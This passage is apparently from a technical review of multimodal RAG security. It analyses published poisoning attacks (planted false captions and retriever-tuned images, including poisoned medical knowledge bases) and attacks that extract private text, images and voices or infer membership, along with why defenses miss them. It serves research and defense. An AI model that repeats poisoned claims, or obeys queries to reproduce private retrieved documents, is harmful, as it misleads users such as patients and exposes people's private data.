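In the conflict experiments, such as those on QIMG-7, researchers give the model false evidence directly. An outsider who wants to mislead a deployed system may instead be able to add or edit an item in its knowledge base and hope that the retriever picks it. This is called poisoning. Many systems draw on sources that outsiders can write to, such as Wikipedia, Reddit and product listings.

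### PoisonedRAG

The standard attack on text RAG is PoisonedRAG, which Wei Zou and colleagues published in 2024. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer, then plants passages in the knowledge base to make the system give that answer. In the version with the weakest assumptions, the attacker has no access to the existing documents, the retriever or the language model. With five planted passages per question in collections of millions of texts, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time against models such as GPT-4 and PaLM 2.

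Those models are now old, and newer ones can resist false text better. In *RAGStress*, Claude Opus 4.6 lost only four points when every retrieved article was false. Smaller models are still easy to mislead. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) reran PoisonedRAG on Llama-3-8B with 100 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 17 replies when the knowledge base was clean, in 60 with one planted passage per question, and in 96 with five. In all 96 cases, at least one of the five passages could produce the attacker's answer on its own.

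A poisoning attack succeeds only if the retriever selects the planted item and the item then changes the generator's answer. A text passage can do both through its wording, by resembling the question and stating the false answer. With a captioned image, the picture may determine whether the retriever selects the item while the caption carries the false claim, so an attack that works on text may fail at retrieval.

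### False captions and false images

Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *MM-POISONRAG*. In their system, a user types a question and CLIP compares it with the images in the knowledge base, ignoring the captions. The best-matching image and its caption then go to LLaVA. The researchers used 125 questions from MultimodalQA, a public dataset, keeping only those that two models got wrong without retrieval. The attacker adds one entry per question.

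| Planted entry | Retriever selects it | Attacker's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 59.2% |
| False caption, original image | 43.2% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| False caption, blank image | 0% | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| False caption, irrelevant photograph | 0% | 5.6% | 58.4% |
| False caption, matching false image | 36.0% | 22.4% | 41.6% |
| The same, with the image tuned to the retriever | 88.8% | 56.8% | 11.2% |

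Poisoning the text alone had no real effect on the answers. About 5% of them matched the attacker's even when the retriever never selected the planted entry, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake on its own. Altering the image and caption together produced the attacker's answer for 22.4% of questions when the attacker had no access to any model, and for 56.8% when they could tune the image using the retriever's parameters.

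Text-only poisoning degraded retrieval when the planted entry kept the original image, although Ha and colleagues write that it degraded neither retrieval nor generation. The share of questions for which the retriever found the genuine entry fell from 83.2% to 48.0%, because the false copy often took its place. The answers did not degrade, because the generator still received the right picture. In the published results, a version with a noisy image has exactly the same 12 figures as the one with an irrelevant photograph, so one set may be a copying error.

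Access to the retriever mainly helped the attacker get planted entries selected. The ratio of attacker's answers to selected planted entries was 62% without access and 64% with it, so the generator was about equally likely to repeat the false claim in both cases.

Adding a reranker didn't reliably help. When the retriever returned five items and LLaVA chose the best one from the images and captions, the success rate of the attack without model access rose from 22.4% to 40.0%, apparently because the reranker favored a caption written to fit the question. The success rate of the attack with retriever access fell somewhat, to 48.8%.

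A second, genuine item in the prompt may offer more protection. On WebQA, another public dataset, the generator received two items, and the retriever selected the tuned entry 99.8% of the time, but only 23.0% of answers matched the attacker's. However, the system answered only 26% of these questions correctly even before the attack, and 16% after it.

### Why the image decides

In CLIP's shared vector space, text and images form separate clusters, so even a highly relevant image lies some distance from the question it answers. A planted image can outrank all the genuine ones if its vector is closer to the question. Planted images were 31% more similar to the questions than the correct images were on MultimodalQA, and 41% more similar on WebQA.

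The gap between the clusters also allows a broader attack that disrupts every answer instead of steering one. Ha and colleagues planted five irrelevant entries whose images lay close to the questions as a group. The retriever then found the correct entry for 1.6% of MultimodalQA questions and no WebQA questions. The attack requires the retriever's parameters and the set of questions, and its images transferred poorly to other retrievers. Images tuned for a single question transferred much better, so an attacker could prepare them on an open retriever and use them against a system whose retriever is secret.

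These results describe systems that search images with a written question and ignore captions. They don't describe three other common designs:

- If a system converts images to text before indexing them, a false description competes as text, and PoisonedRAG is the closer precedent.
- If it retrieves whole pages as pictures, a false sentence is part of the image, so there may be no separate caption to alter.
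- If it scores captions as well as images, a false caption can help an entry rank highly.

### Attacks through captions alone

*Hidden in the Metadata* (Edemacu and Shokri, 2026) studies systems of the last type, whose retrieval score is a weighted average of two similarities, $\alpha\langle e_q,e_{\text{img}}\rangle+(1-\alpha)\langle e_q,e_{\text{meta}}\rangle$, where $e_q$ is the question's vector and $e_{\text{img}}$ and $e_{\text{meta}}$ are the vectors of the image and its caption. The attacker knows the question but has no access to the models and leaves every image untouched. This is realistic for an online shop or a news archive that controls its photographs but lets many people write descriptions.

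The attack worked, which limits how far the text-only result from Ha and colleagues can be generalized. But the way captions count in retrieval may not be the whole reason. The two studies overlap on MultimodalQA, where both tested CLIP and LLaVA with false captions on genuine images:

| | Ha and colleagues | Edemacu and Shokri |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever selects the planted entry | 43.2% | 40.4% |
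| Attack success | 4.8% | 40.1% |
| Correct answers before the attack | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| Correct answers after the attack | 60.0% | 41.3% |

The retrievers selected the planted entries about equally often, so most of the difference arose after retrieval. The later study's false captions may have been more forceful, or its prompt may have given captions more prominence. The two studies also used different questions. A fair test would put the same false captions into both systems.

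The success rates also have different definitions. Ha and colleagues count an answer as a success if it matches the one the attacker chose. Edemacu and Shokri count any answer that appears in the planted caption, which can include answers the model would have given anyway. On WebQA with SigLIP, another retriever, the planted caption reached the generator for only 11.4% of questions. The published success rate with the generator BLIP-2 was 25.4%, so more than half of those successes must have had a cause other than the planted caption.

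Their highest rate, 91.6%, came from SigLIP on MultimodalQA, where the retriever had found the right image for only 15% of questions before the attack, so the planted entries had few correct images to outrank. The fall in correct answers measures the damage better. With CLIP and LLaVA, accuracy fell by 18 points on MultimodalQA and by 30 points on WebQA, from 38.3% to 7.9%.

### Questions that include a photograph

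The picture an attacker must plant depends on what the user sends. *Poisoned-MRAG* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) attacked systems in which the user submits a photograph with a written question, such as "Which building is this?" The retriever compares both with a collection of image-text pairs. For each query, the attacker knows the photograph and the question and plants five pairs in the collection.

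One version of the attack needs no access to the models, but the planted image doesn't match its text, so a human moderator could notice. In the other version, the image and text match, but the attacker needs access to the retriever. On InfoSeek, a collection of 481,782 image-text pairs, the mismatched version produced the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average across eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and reduced average accuracy from 94% to 2%. The matched version produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time and reduced accuracy to 6%.

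A version of PoisonedRAG with ordinary generated illustrations failed almost completely. On InfoSeek, the retriever selected 5% of the attack's entries, and none changed the answer to the attacker's. On OVEN, a similar collection, the retriever selected 29%, but the attack succeeded only 2% of the time. PoisonedRAG, the best-known attack on text RAG, therefore doesn't transfer to this design without changes, but attacks made for this design can be at least as successful as PoisonedRAG was on text.

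It is reasonable to assume that an attacker knows the user's photograph in advance when it is a manufacturer's product picture that thousands of shoppers might upload, but not when someone has just taken it with a phone. The experiment also used only 50 questions per collection and models from 2024 or early 2025.

### Retrieval designs as defenses

Liu and colleagues tested three changes to how the system searches, using 20 InfoSeek questions. The system searched with only the photograph, with only the written question, or with each separately before merging the results.

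| Search method | Correct answers, no attack | Mismatched attack succeeds | Matched attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and text together | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| Image only | 35% | 85% | 60% |
| Text only | 15% | 40% | 75% |
| Separate searches, merged | 60% | 85% | 65% |

Every alternative made the attacks less successful but badly damaged ordinary accuracy. Text-only search protected best against mismatched pairs but left the system nearly useless, because a question like "Which building is this?" contains little information without its photograph.

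Merged search keeps the most accuracy, but even that would rarely be worth the cost. Suppose a share $p$ of questions is under the matched attack. Assume, generously, that merged search gives a correct answer whenever the attack fails, which would be 35% of the time, and that the original design never does. Merged search then has the higher overall accuracy only if

$$0.60(1-p)+0.35p>0.95(1-p)$$

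which requires $p$ to exceed one half. With the same generous assumptions, the other designs need an even larger share. An operator might accept some loss if the attacker's answer would do far more harm than an ordinary mistake, but a loss of 35 points is hard to justify against an attack on a few chosen questions. With 20 questions, each answer moves a score by five points, so the exact figures are uncertain.

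Other defenses worked against one version of the attack but not the other. The mismatched version's planted entries shared an image, so removing duplicate images cut its success on InfoSeek from 98% to 54%, but this had no effect on the matched version. Processing every image to remove small alterations lowered the matched version's success on OVEN by 66 percentage points and the mismatched version's by 4. This processing took about 23 hours on four high-end graphics processors, and it lowered accuracy from 82% to 70% when there was no attack.

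### Attackers who do not know the question

All the targeted attacks so far assume that the attacker knows what someone will ask. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) dropped this assumption in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. The system they attack takes a patient's medical image, finds the most similar image in a knowledge base, and gives the model that image with its report. The attacker wants to cause wrong diagnoses in general and doesn't need the patients' images or the questions. They do need a sample of the knowledge base, which they might collect by using the system. They plant 40 entries, less than 1% of the knowledge base.

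Chest X-rays look much alike, so it is hard to get a planted image retrieved ahead of the many similar ones. But this similarity also helps the attacker, because the X-rays fall into a limited number of recurring types, and planted images that cover the common types will sometimes match an unknown patient. The planted reports contain plausible errors, such as the wrong severity, because models often corrected obvious ones.

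Yang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. On average, the models performed 8.78% worse with a poisoned knowledge base than with a clean one. The table shows some of GPT-5's results, on a scale where 0 is equivalent to guessing and 100 is perfect. Small differences between the clean and poisoned scores mean little, because the clean scores are averages over several retrievers and the poisoned scores are for one retriever, CLIP.

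| GPT-5's task | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | Poisoned retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions, IU-XRay | 88.3 | 93.9 | 92.0 |
| Yes/no questions, MIMIC-CXR | 61.3 | 73.2 | 63.5 |
| Multiple-choice questions, MIMIC-CXR | 74.7 | 81.2 | 70.3 |
| Tissue classification, CRC100k | 45.4 | 92.0 | 77.4 |
| Tissue classification, MHIST | 31.4 | 69.2 | 48.9 |

The effect is much smaller than in attacks on known questions, but the assumptions are much weaker. In four of these five rows, GPT-5 still did better with the poisoned knowledge base than without retrieval. A hospital that monitored only average accuracy could therefore conclude that its system was working well, even while the attack harmed patients whose images matched a planted one.

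Yang and colleagues also report that GPT-5 scored no better than guessing on CRC100k in the cases where the retriever selected a planted entry. They don't give a score without the attack for the same cases, so some may have been harder from the start. Another experiment gives better evidence that the planted reports matter, because performance recovered when the researchers kept the altered images but restored the correct reports. It also recovered when they kept the false reports but stopped altering the images, so this attack depends on both conditions too.

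The attacks of 2026 have become more realistic in different ways. Edemacu and Shokri's attacker changes only captions but knows the question. The medical attacker doesn't know the question, but alters images and needs a sample of the collection. Neither study shows that an attack can work when the attacker changes only captions and doesn't know the question.

### Filters that miss planted items

Some defenses for text RAG look for signs of tampering, and others reword the user's question so that planted items no longer match it closely. Rewording did little in the multimodal experiments. It reduced the attack success rate from 56.8% to 51.2% in Ha and colleagues' strongest setting, and from 40.1% to 37.6% for Edemacu and Shokri's attack with CLIP and LLaVA. In *Poisoned-MRAG*, which tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on InfoSeek, rewording lowered the matched attack's success rate from 94% to 74%,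 but it lowered the mismatched attack's rate only from 98% to 95%. The system reworded the text but left the user's photograph unchanged, so a planted image could still match the photograph.

Ha and colleagues also tried a perplexity filter, which looks for text to which a language model assigns low probability, and a check of whether each image agreed with its caption. Neither detected anything. A detector that combined signals from text and images flagged between 3.2% and 10.4% of planted entries, depending on the attack. The researchers had set its threshold to flag 5% of clean entries, so against some attacks it did worse than flagging 5% of entries at random.

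Checking whether captions agree with their images also fails against caption-only attacks. Edemacu and Shokri found that false and genuine captions had heavily overlapping similarity scores. A caption can describe most of a picture accurately and be wrong about the one detail that matters. Yang and colleagues tested a similar check and two filters that remove unusual or suspiciously similar entries, and the retriever still selected planted entries about as often as it did without these defenses. All these filters measure general resemblance rather than whether a claim is true.

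### What attack success rates hide

Researchers usually judge a defense by how many successful attacks it stops. In October 2026, Dahal and Xiong showed for text RAG how misleading this can be. They ran the same questions in four conditions: with a clean and a poisoned knowledge base, each with and without the defense. They then counted the answers that contained the attacker's target. For TrustRAG, a defense that filters suspicious passages and tries to resolve contradictions, the counts out of 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each were:

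| Knowledge base | No defense | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| Poisoned | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG stopped the target from appearing in 20 of the 60 affected answers, so a conventional report could credit it with preventing a third of the attacks. But the target also appeared in 20 answers that had been free of it. If $P$ is the number prevented and $J$ the number introduced, the net reduction is

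$$N=P-J=20-20=0$$

Poisoning added 43 answers containing the target without TrustRAG and 31 with it. The total number of such answers under poisoning was the same in both cases. The increase was smaller with TrustRAG only because TrustRAG made the target appear in 12 more answers when nobody had attacked the system.

These counts also include answers that mention the attacker's target only to reject it. TRC Bench's factuality score may have the same problem. When Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed answers, they confirmed 16 of the 20 failures that TrustRAG appeared to prevent, but only 6 of the 20 it appeared to introduce. In the other 14, TrustRAG's answer named the false claim while questioning or rejecting it. TrustRAG therefore prevented more failures than it introduced. A model judge that counted only answers endorsing the false claim found 35 without TrustRAG and 11 with it.

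The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two defenses. On questions from Natural Questions, more of TrustRAG's answers contained the attacker's target answer than a rival defense's did (46 against 42), but far fewer endorsed it (7 against 20). It is unclear how useful TrustRAG's answers are when there is no attack, because the judge reached no verdict on whether 147 of 200 such answers on HotpotQA were correct.

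A simple warning to be careful with unreliable evidence worsened Llama-3-8B's results under both scoring methods. The number of answers endorsing the attacker's claim rose from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. The prompt for TRC Bench's factuality task contains a similar warning, which may not help.

A defense's effectiveness can also depend on how many passages an attacker plants. Two detectors that look for unusual patterns in retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 affected answers when there was one planted passage per question, but none of 96 when there were five. A single planted passage stands out among four genuine ones, but planted passages stand out much less when they make up most of the results. A multimodal defense tested against only one planted image could have the same weakness.

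None of the four multimodal studies tracks individual questions through all four conditions. Liu and colleagues come closest, since they report average results for clean and attacked systems, with and without some of their defenses. But in an average, the failures a defense prevents offset the ones it introduces. For example, when image processing lowered accuracy on OVEN from 82% to 70%, it may have made six of the 41 correct answers wrong, or made ten wrong and corrected four of the nine that were already wrong. The researchers could find out by comparing the individual answers they already have.

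Edemacu and Shokri compare answers to reworded questions under attack with answers to the original questions without an attack, so they don't measure how rewording alone affects the system. Yang and colleagues measure their filters only by whether the retriever still selects planted entries. A filter that also removed the rare cases a doctor most needs to find would score no worse.

### Official guidance in France

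France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, a guide to securing RAG systems, on November 17, 2026. The agency's summary lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as the guide's main concerns. Poisoning mainly threatens integrity, although an attack that ruins every answer also affects availability. The guide also covers risks from external sources, including how a system accesses, selects and uses them. According to ANSSI, attackers have already used some of the published attacks on such systems.

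The summary doesn't mention images, audio or video, so it is unclear whether the guide has separate advice for them. ANSSI's earlier general guide, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative*, notes that a system's documents may include text, images, sound and video, but it concentrates on systems that produce text and excludes security problems caused by data quality. Campus Cyber's *Guide d'implémentation des recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative* (2026) dates this earlier guide to April 29, 2024.

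## Leakage of private documents and images

An attacker may be able to steal from a knowledge base just by asking questions, which every customer of a public chatbot is allowed to do, whereas poisoning it requires a way to add or change an item.

Such an attacker may attempt data extraction, to obtain private content they have never seen, or membership inference, to find out whether the knowledge base contains an item they already have. For example, if an employer has a job applicant's chest scan and can confirm that a cancer clinic's system stores the same scan, they learn that the applicant is a patient there, even if the system reveals none of the record. Earlier research on membership inference looked at a model's training data, but *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains that in RAG the target is the collection the system searches. Membership inference also has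 legitimate uses, as when a photographer checks whether a company has added their pictures to a database without permission.

### Extracting text

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) set the baseline for text in *The Good and The Bad*. They built one system on the 500,000 Enron emails and another on 200,000 conversations between doctors and patients, and sent 250 queries to each. One part of every query steered the retriever, and the other told the model to reproduce what it had received. The retriever returned two documents per query.

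The untargeted attack used random text from the web to steer retrieval. With GPT-3.5 as the generator, 116 of the 250 queries made the email system copy at least 20 tokens (about 15 words) from its collection, and 115 did so in the medical system. With the same generator, the targeted attack, which sought particular kinds of information, extracted 205 pieces of personal information from the emails, such as phone numbers, and 148 medical conversations about diseases the researchers had chosen.

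Retrieval also changed how much a model leaked from its training data. Zeng and colleagues tested this with GPT-Neo-1.3B, a small model trained partly on the Enron emails. Given the openings of 1,000 training examples, the model continued 213 of them with text close to the original. With retrieved documents in the prompt, that number fell to between 33 and 70. But when the retrieved documents were themselves emails, the model leaked from those too. In that setup, 5,000 targeted queries extracted 82 phone numbers, 65 of them from the retrieved emails, compared with 27 without retrieval. The total number of email addresses extracted fell from 245 without retrieval to 24 with it.

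Those models are obsolete, but the attack still works on some recent ones. In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) ran six published attacks on newer models, with 200 queries each. The table compares the 2024 attack with RAG-Thief, which adapts its queries to earlier answers. It shows the share of queries that made the system reveal a large part of at least one retrieved Enron email, averaged over three system designs.

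| Model | Attack of Zeng and colleagues | RAG-Thief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-flash | 88.5% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.5% | 4.0% |
| o4-mini | 31.7% | 46.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 14.0% | 97.5% |
| Qwen-3-235B | 0.5% | 98.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.2% | 97.3% |

DeepSeek-V3 looks almost perfectly safe in one column and almost defenseless in the other, while GPT-5.1 shows the reverse. A test with a single attack is therefore weak evidence of how private a system is. TRC Bench's privacy score, which counts refusals of direct questions, is even weaker evidence.

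The total amount leaked depends on how often a query triggers a leak and how many different documents the queries reach. *LeakDojo* reports that multiplying the two gives a good estimate. For Gemini-3-flash and the older attack, 88.5% of queries triggered a leak, and the queries reached 87.4% of the largest possible number of distinct passages, so the estimate is $0.885\times0.874=0.77$. The measured figure was 0.72.

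Models that followed instructions better tended to leak more (a correlation of 0.58), as did systems whose answers were more faithful to their documents. This makes sense because the attack relies on two behaviors that operators want, obeying the user and sticking to the retrieved text. The correlation is moderate, though, and the table shows how much it could depend on the choice of attack.

### Asking whether a text is stored

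In *Is My Data in Your Retrieval Database?*, Anderson, Amit and Goldsteen (2024) tested membership inference on text. They stored 8,000 of 10,000 Enron emails and 8,000 of 10,000 medical questions. They then gave the system a text and asked whether that text appeared in the retrieved context. When a text was stored, the retriever found it more than 95% of the time, because the query contained the text.

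With the best wording for each model, Llama 3 8B answered yes to 95% of the stored medical questions and 20% of the others. Flan-UL2, an older Google model, answered yes to every stored question, but also to 61% of the others. A common summary of such results is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen stored item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen outside one. Guessing gives 0.5. The published average over three models and both datasets is 0.80 from the answers alone, and 0.90 if the attacker can also see the probabilities behind them. For yes-or-no answers, the AUC is the average of the detection rate and the share of outside items correctly rejected, and the published rates give about 0.74. The 0.80 may therefore be somewhat high, possibly because it combines the best results from different wordings.

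In these tests, half the items were in the knowledge base. An attacker in the real world may be checking items that are rarely there. If a share $\pi$ of the items is stored, and the system says yes to a share $T$ of stored items and $F$ of outside ones, the probability that a yes is right is

$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

At Llama's rates, an item that the attack identifies as stored has an 83% chance of being stored when half the items are, and about a 5% chance when one in a hundred is. The attack is therefore much more dangerous to someone the attacker already suspects of being a patient than to someone chosen at random.

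### Copied images and transcribed pages

A system that stores images can leak them in two ways. It can return a copy of the image, which researchers call direct leakage, or describe its contents in words, which they call indirect leakage. If a company keeps a chart of next year's planned layoffs in its knowledge base, an outsider could learn the numbers from either a copy of the chart or a sentence that states them. Each kind of leak needs its own measure, because comparing pixels would miss the sentence and comparing words would miss the copied chart.

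*Beyond Text* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapted the 2024 text attack to images and speech, with 500 queries in each setting. Random text again steered the retriever, which returned one item at a time. The image collections were 79,789 medical images with captions, 1,539 handwritten pages and 10,539 web photographs. The speech collections were 33,079 medical recordings and 50,870 general clips. The table shows how many distinct items leaked when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the generator.

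| Private items | Output | Retrieved | Leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Image | 101 | 81 by pixels, 77 by visual features |
| Handwritten pages | Image | 75 | 69 by pixels, 73 by visual features |
| Web photographs | Image | 105 | 65 by pixels, 61 by visual features |
| Handwritten pages | Text | 75 | 75 by words |
| Web photographs | Text | 105 | 35 by words, 73 by a model judge |
| Medical recordings | Text | 211 | 183 by words |
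| General speech clips | Text | 177 | 170 by words |

Gemini produced near-copies of 81 of the 101 medical images that the retriever found. Of the 500 queries, 366 led to a near-copy, but many of these copies were of the same image. 277 queries led to both a near-copy and more than 80% of the caption's words, exposing 50 distinct image-caption pairs.

The figure of 81 depends on where the researchers drew the line. They counted an image as copied if the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between its pixels and the original's, was below 90. A second measure, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), had to exceed 30, and by that measure only 46 images were copies. For ordinary images with pixel values from 0 to 255, however, the second measure is only another way of writing the first:

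$$\text{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

A ratio of 30 corresponds to an error of 65, so the second test is the first with a stricter limit and can't independently confirm it. Lowering the limit from 90 to 65 removes 35 of the 81 copies.

SIFT, the measure based on visual features, is a better check because it matches distinctive points, such as corners, even if the overall brightness has changed. It gives a similar count for Gemini's medical images. For the web photographs with Lumina-mGPT, an open model, the pixel measure gives 88 copies and SIFT gives 39. SIFT's limit is also low, since a match on just over a tenth of the points was enough. Zhang and colleagues chose lenient limits deliberately, arguing that a partial resemblance can already expose private details. That is reasonable for a face or a signature, but it means an image counted as copied may only partly resemble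 the original.

Handwriting was the clearest case of leakage through text output. Gemini transcribed every handwritten page that the retriever found. Among older open models, Qwen2.5-VL transcribed 73 of 75 pages and LLaVA-v1.6 transcribed 56. Storing a company's documents only as scanned images therefore does not protect their text from leaking.

Photographs are harder to score because an image has no single correct description. The researchers compared each answer with the photograph's original caption by measuring the share of words in common and by having a model judge whether both texts described the same picture. The model judge found twice as many leaks as the word overlap measure. It was Gemini 2.0 Flash itself, so it may have favored its own descriptions. A matching description can also be harmless if it is as general as "a dog on a beach," which fits many photographs and reveals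 little about any one of them.

### Recordings and voices

Speech leaks as text much as handwriting does. With Gemini, 432 of 500 queries on the medical recordings produced more than 80% of the words in the retrieved recording. Qwen2.5-Omni leaked 157 of the 211 recordings by this measure, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 leaked 128.

A copied recording also contains a voice, which a text document lacks. Zhang and colleagues tested this only with MiniCPM-o, which can generate speech directly. Their three measures gave very different results. Two compare acoustic features, MFCC (the spectrum of the sound) and chroma (its pitches), and in the third, a model judges whether two clips are the same.

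| Collection | Retrieved | Copied by MFCC | Copied by chroma | Copied by model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical recordings | 211 | 200 | 207 | 84 |
| General speech clips | 177 | 90 | 146 | 154 |

The medical recordings leaked more by the first measure and less by the third. A good number of recordings came back in recognizable form, but it is hard to conclude more than that until someone listens to a sample.

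The researchers also tried to identify the speaker. For each of 250 generated clips, they ranked 1,000 candidate voices by similarity. With MFCC features, the right voice was in the top 10 for 20 clips and in the top 100 for 79. Random ranking would give about 2.5 and 25, so the generated speech preserved some of the original voice. With chroma features, the right voice was in the top 100 for only 32 clips, barely better than chance. Zhang and colleagues write that an attacker could "reliably infer speaker identity," but even with MFCC features, the right voice was outside the top 10 for 92% of clips. A modern voice-recognition model might do much better than these simple features.

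### Finding an image in the collection

*Do Multimodal RAG Systems Leak Data?* (Al-Lawati and Wang, 2026) reports the closest visual counterpart to the text membership test. The attacker submits an image and asks whether any retrieved image matches it. The system uses CLIP to find 20 candidates, a reranker keeps the best five, and a vision-language model answers yes or no. Half the test images were in the knowledge base.

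In a second test, the attacker submits an image known to be stored and tries to get its caption word for word. For a medical scan, the caption could contain the diagnosis. The table gives averages over three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Cosmos-Reason1 and InternVL3.5.

| Collection | Items stored | Image detection, F1 | Exact caption recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web photographs | 2,500 | 0.97 | 68% |
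| Medical images | 2,500 | 0.91 | 41% |
| Pokémon pictures | 633 | 0.96 | 72% |
| Objects from several angles | 832 | 0.95 | 75% |

Qwen2.5-VL had the highest F1 of the three models, 0.993, on the Pokémon pictures. The medical images were somewhat harder, but false alarms on them were very rare. Cosmos-Reason1 detected 91% of the stored medical images, and 99.7% of its yes answers were right. If only one image in a hundred were stored, by the formula above roughly 75% of its yes answers would still be right, compared with about 5% for Llama on the medical texts.

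Part of the reason may be that the two tests are not equally hard. A retrieved copy of an image is identical to the one submitted, and capable vision models are good at spotting the match. This leak gets worse as models get better at comparing images. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, almost always answered no, with an F1 between 0.004 and 0.31. On medical images, the newer Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.944, against 0.893 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

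Operators often crop or resize images before storing them, so Al-Lawati and Wang also altered the stored copies of the web photographs. They cropped them, removed the color, blurred them, covered a small patch, added noise, or rotated or flipped them. Average F1 ranged from 0.60 for rotation to 0.96 for the alteration with the least effect.

When half the images are stored, an F1 of 0.60 is worse than the 0.67 an attacker would get by always guessing yes, which has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. But F1 is a poor measure of the danger here. On rotated Pokémon pictures, Qwen2.5-VL found only 45% of the stored images, yet 97% of its yes answers were correct. Rotation made the system miss more images, but its yes answers remained almost as reliable. An attacker could also submit the same picture in several orientations, so rotating the files is unlikely to protect them for long.

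All this assumes that the user can submit an image. Many systems search images but accept only typed questions, and an attacker can't paste a picture into a typed question as they could a paragraph. Even a good caption often fails to retrieve the right image. In *ImageAuditor*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) optimized the wording of the queries instead and distinguished stored images from others with an AUC above 0.80, using four queries per image. By default, their method assumes that the attacker has access to the system's embedding model. At a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of outside images, it found about half of the stored ones. If one image in a hundred were stored, only about 9% of the flagged images would be stored ones, so a photographer would need further evidence before accusing anyone.

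*ImageAuditor* and *MrM* (2025), an earlier attack on multimodal systems, both state that membership tests for text don't transfer directly. Al-Lawati and Wang nevertheless succeeded with nearly the same method that Anderson and colleagues had used for text, submitting the item and asking whether it is present. These findings are compatible because the method transfers only when the query can contain the item.

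### Why medical captions leaked less

Caption recovery was lower for medical images than for web photographs mostly because of the reranker, rather than because models are more careful with medical images or the scans are too complex. In the caption test, the reranker compared the submitted image with the stored captions, and many medical captions describe details that are hard to match to a picture. The right item stayed among the top five for only 60% of the medical images, compared with 89% of the web photographs.

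Without the reranker, the right item was always in the prompt, and average caption recovery rose from 41% to 66% for medical images and from 68% to 75% for web photographs. The gap between them shrank from 27 points to nine. The reranker had reduced leakage by leaving the right item out of the prompt, so a doctor who used the same search to find a matching case would often have missed it too.

Al-Lawati and Wang put the average recovery for non-medical images at 75%, although their detailed results average about 72% over the three collections.

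The number of retrieved items has a mixed effect. More items make it likelier that the right one reaches the model, but also give the model more captions to confuse. The results for medical images, with the reranker, were:

| Items in the prompt | Right item present | Qwen2.5-VL | Cosmos-Reason1 | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.7% | 45.1% | 37.5% | 41.0% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 58.1% | 44.9% | 41.9% |
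| 20 | 100% | 70.2% | 42.3% | 33.8% |

Only Qwen2.5-VL shows the consistent increase in leakage that the paper describes. InternVL3.5 leaked least when the right caption was guaranteed to be in its input. Zhang and colleagues also found in *Beyond Text* that retrieving more images produced few additional copies, because the models usually generate one picture per answer and sometimes blend several images.

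Image order also affected the membership test. The submitted image normally came after the retrieved ones, and putting it first made detection much less successful, especially for Qwen2.5-VL and Cosmos-Reason1. Order also determined which source many models followed in the conflict experiments, so the effect isn't limited to privacy. Putting the submitted image first could serve as a defense, but the researchers tested it only against the attack, and a model that compares images less well may also answer ordinary questions less well.

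### Which leaks carry over

Both kinds of attack on text also work on images, and extraction works on speech too, because the retrieved item is in the prompt, where the model can read it and a user can ask for it. Images and speech also create new risks. Voices, faces, signatures and the look of a scan can identify a person even when no name appears, and the link between an image and its caption lets an attacker use an anonymous scan to find a diagnosis.

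The published rates can't establish whether images leak more than text. The table below expresses the result for each extraction study's medical collection in four ways. The results are from GPT-3.5 for text and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the other two.

| | Text | Images | Speech, as text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries that caused a leak | 46% | 73% | 86% |
| Distinct leaks as a share of items retrieved | 32% | 80% | 87% |
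| Distinct leaks per 100 queries | 42 | 16 | 37 |
| Distinct leaks as a share of the collection | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.55% |

Text looks safest by the first two measures but leaks the most by the third. The text system retrieved two documents per query, while the others retrieved one, and the text attack stopped after 250 queries, before repeats became as common as in the other attacks. A leak also meant something different in each test: 20 copied tokens for text, a low pixel error for images, and 80% of a recording's words for audio. A newer model might have leaked far more of the text, as GPT-5.1 did with the Enron emails. A fair test would need the same records, model, and query budget for each system, and one list of private facts to look for in the answers.

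Leakage in the last row was low mostly because the retriever kept returning the same few pictures for random text, so 500 queries reached only 101 of 79,789 medical images. With a different encoder, BLIP, the same number of queries returned nearly 300 distinct images. *Walking the Embedding Space* (Jica, Verberne and colleagues, October 2026) reports an adaptive attack on systems that return images. The attack recovered up to 611 distinct radiology images in 2,500 queries, and up to 5.6 times as many distinct items as an attack that doesn't adapt. The low coverage in the earlier study is therefore due more to a simple attack than to a safe design.

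A larger collection makes membership inference harder, at least for captions. When Al-Lawati and Wang enlarged the medical collection to 5,000 and then 10,000 items, caption recovery fell because the collection contained more similar scans. A hospital archive could hold millions of items. The published attacks also targeted only small, open models. Larger collections probably make this attack harder and stronger models probably make it easier, but these experiments don't show which effect is larger.

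### Defenses tried on text and on images

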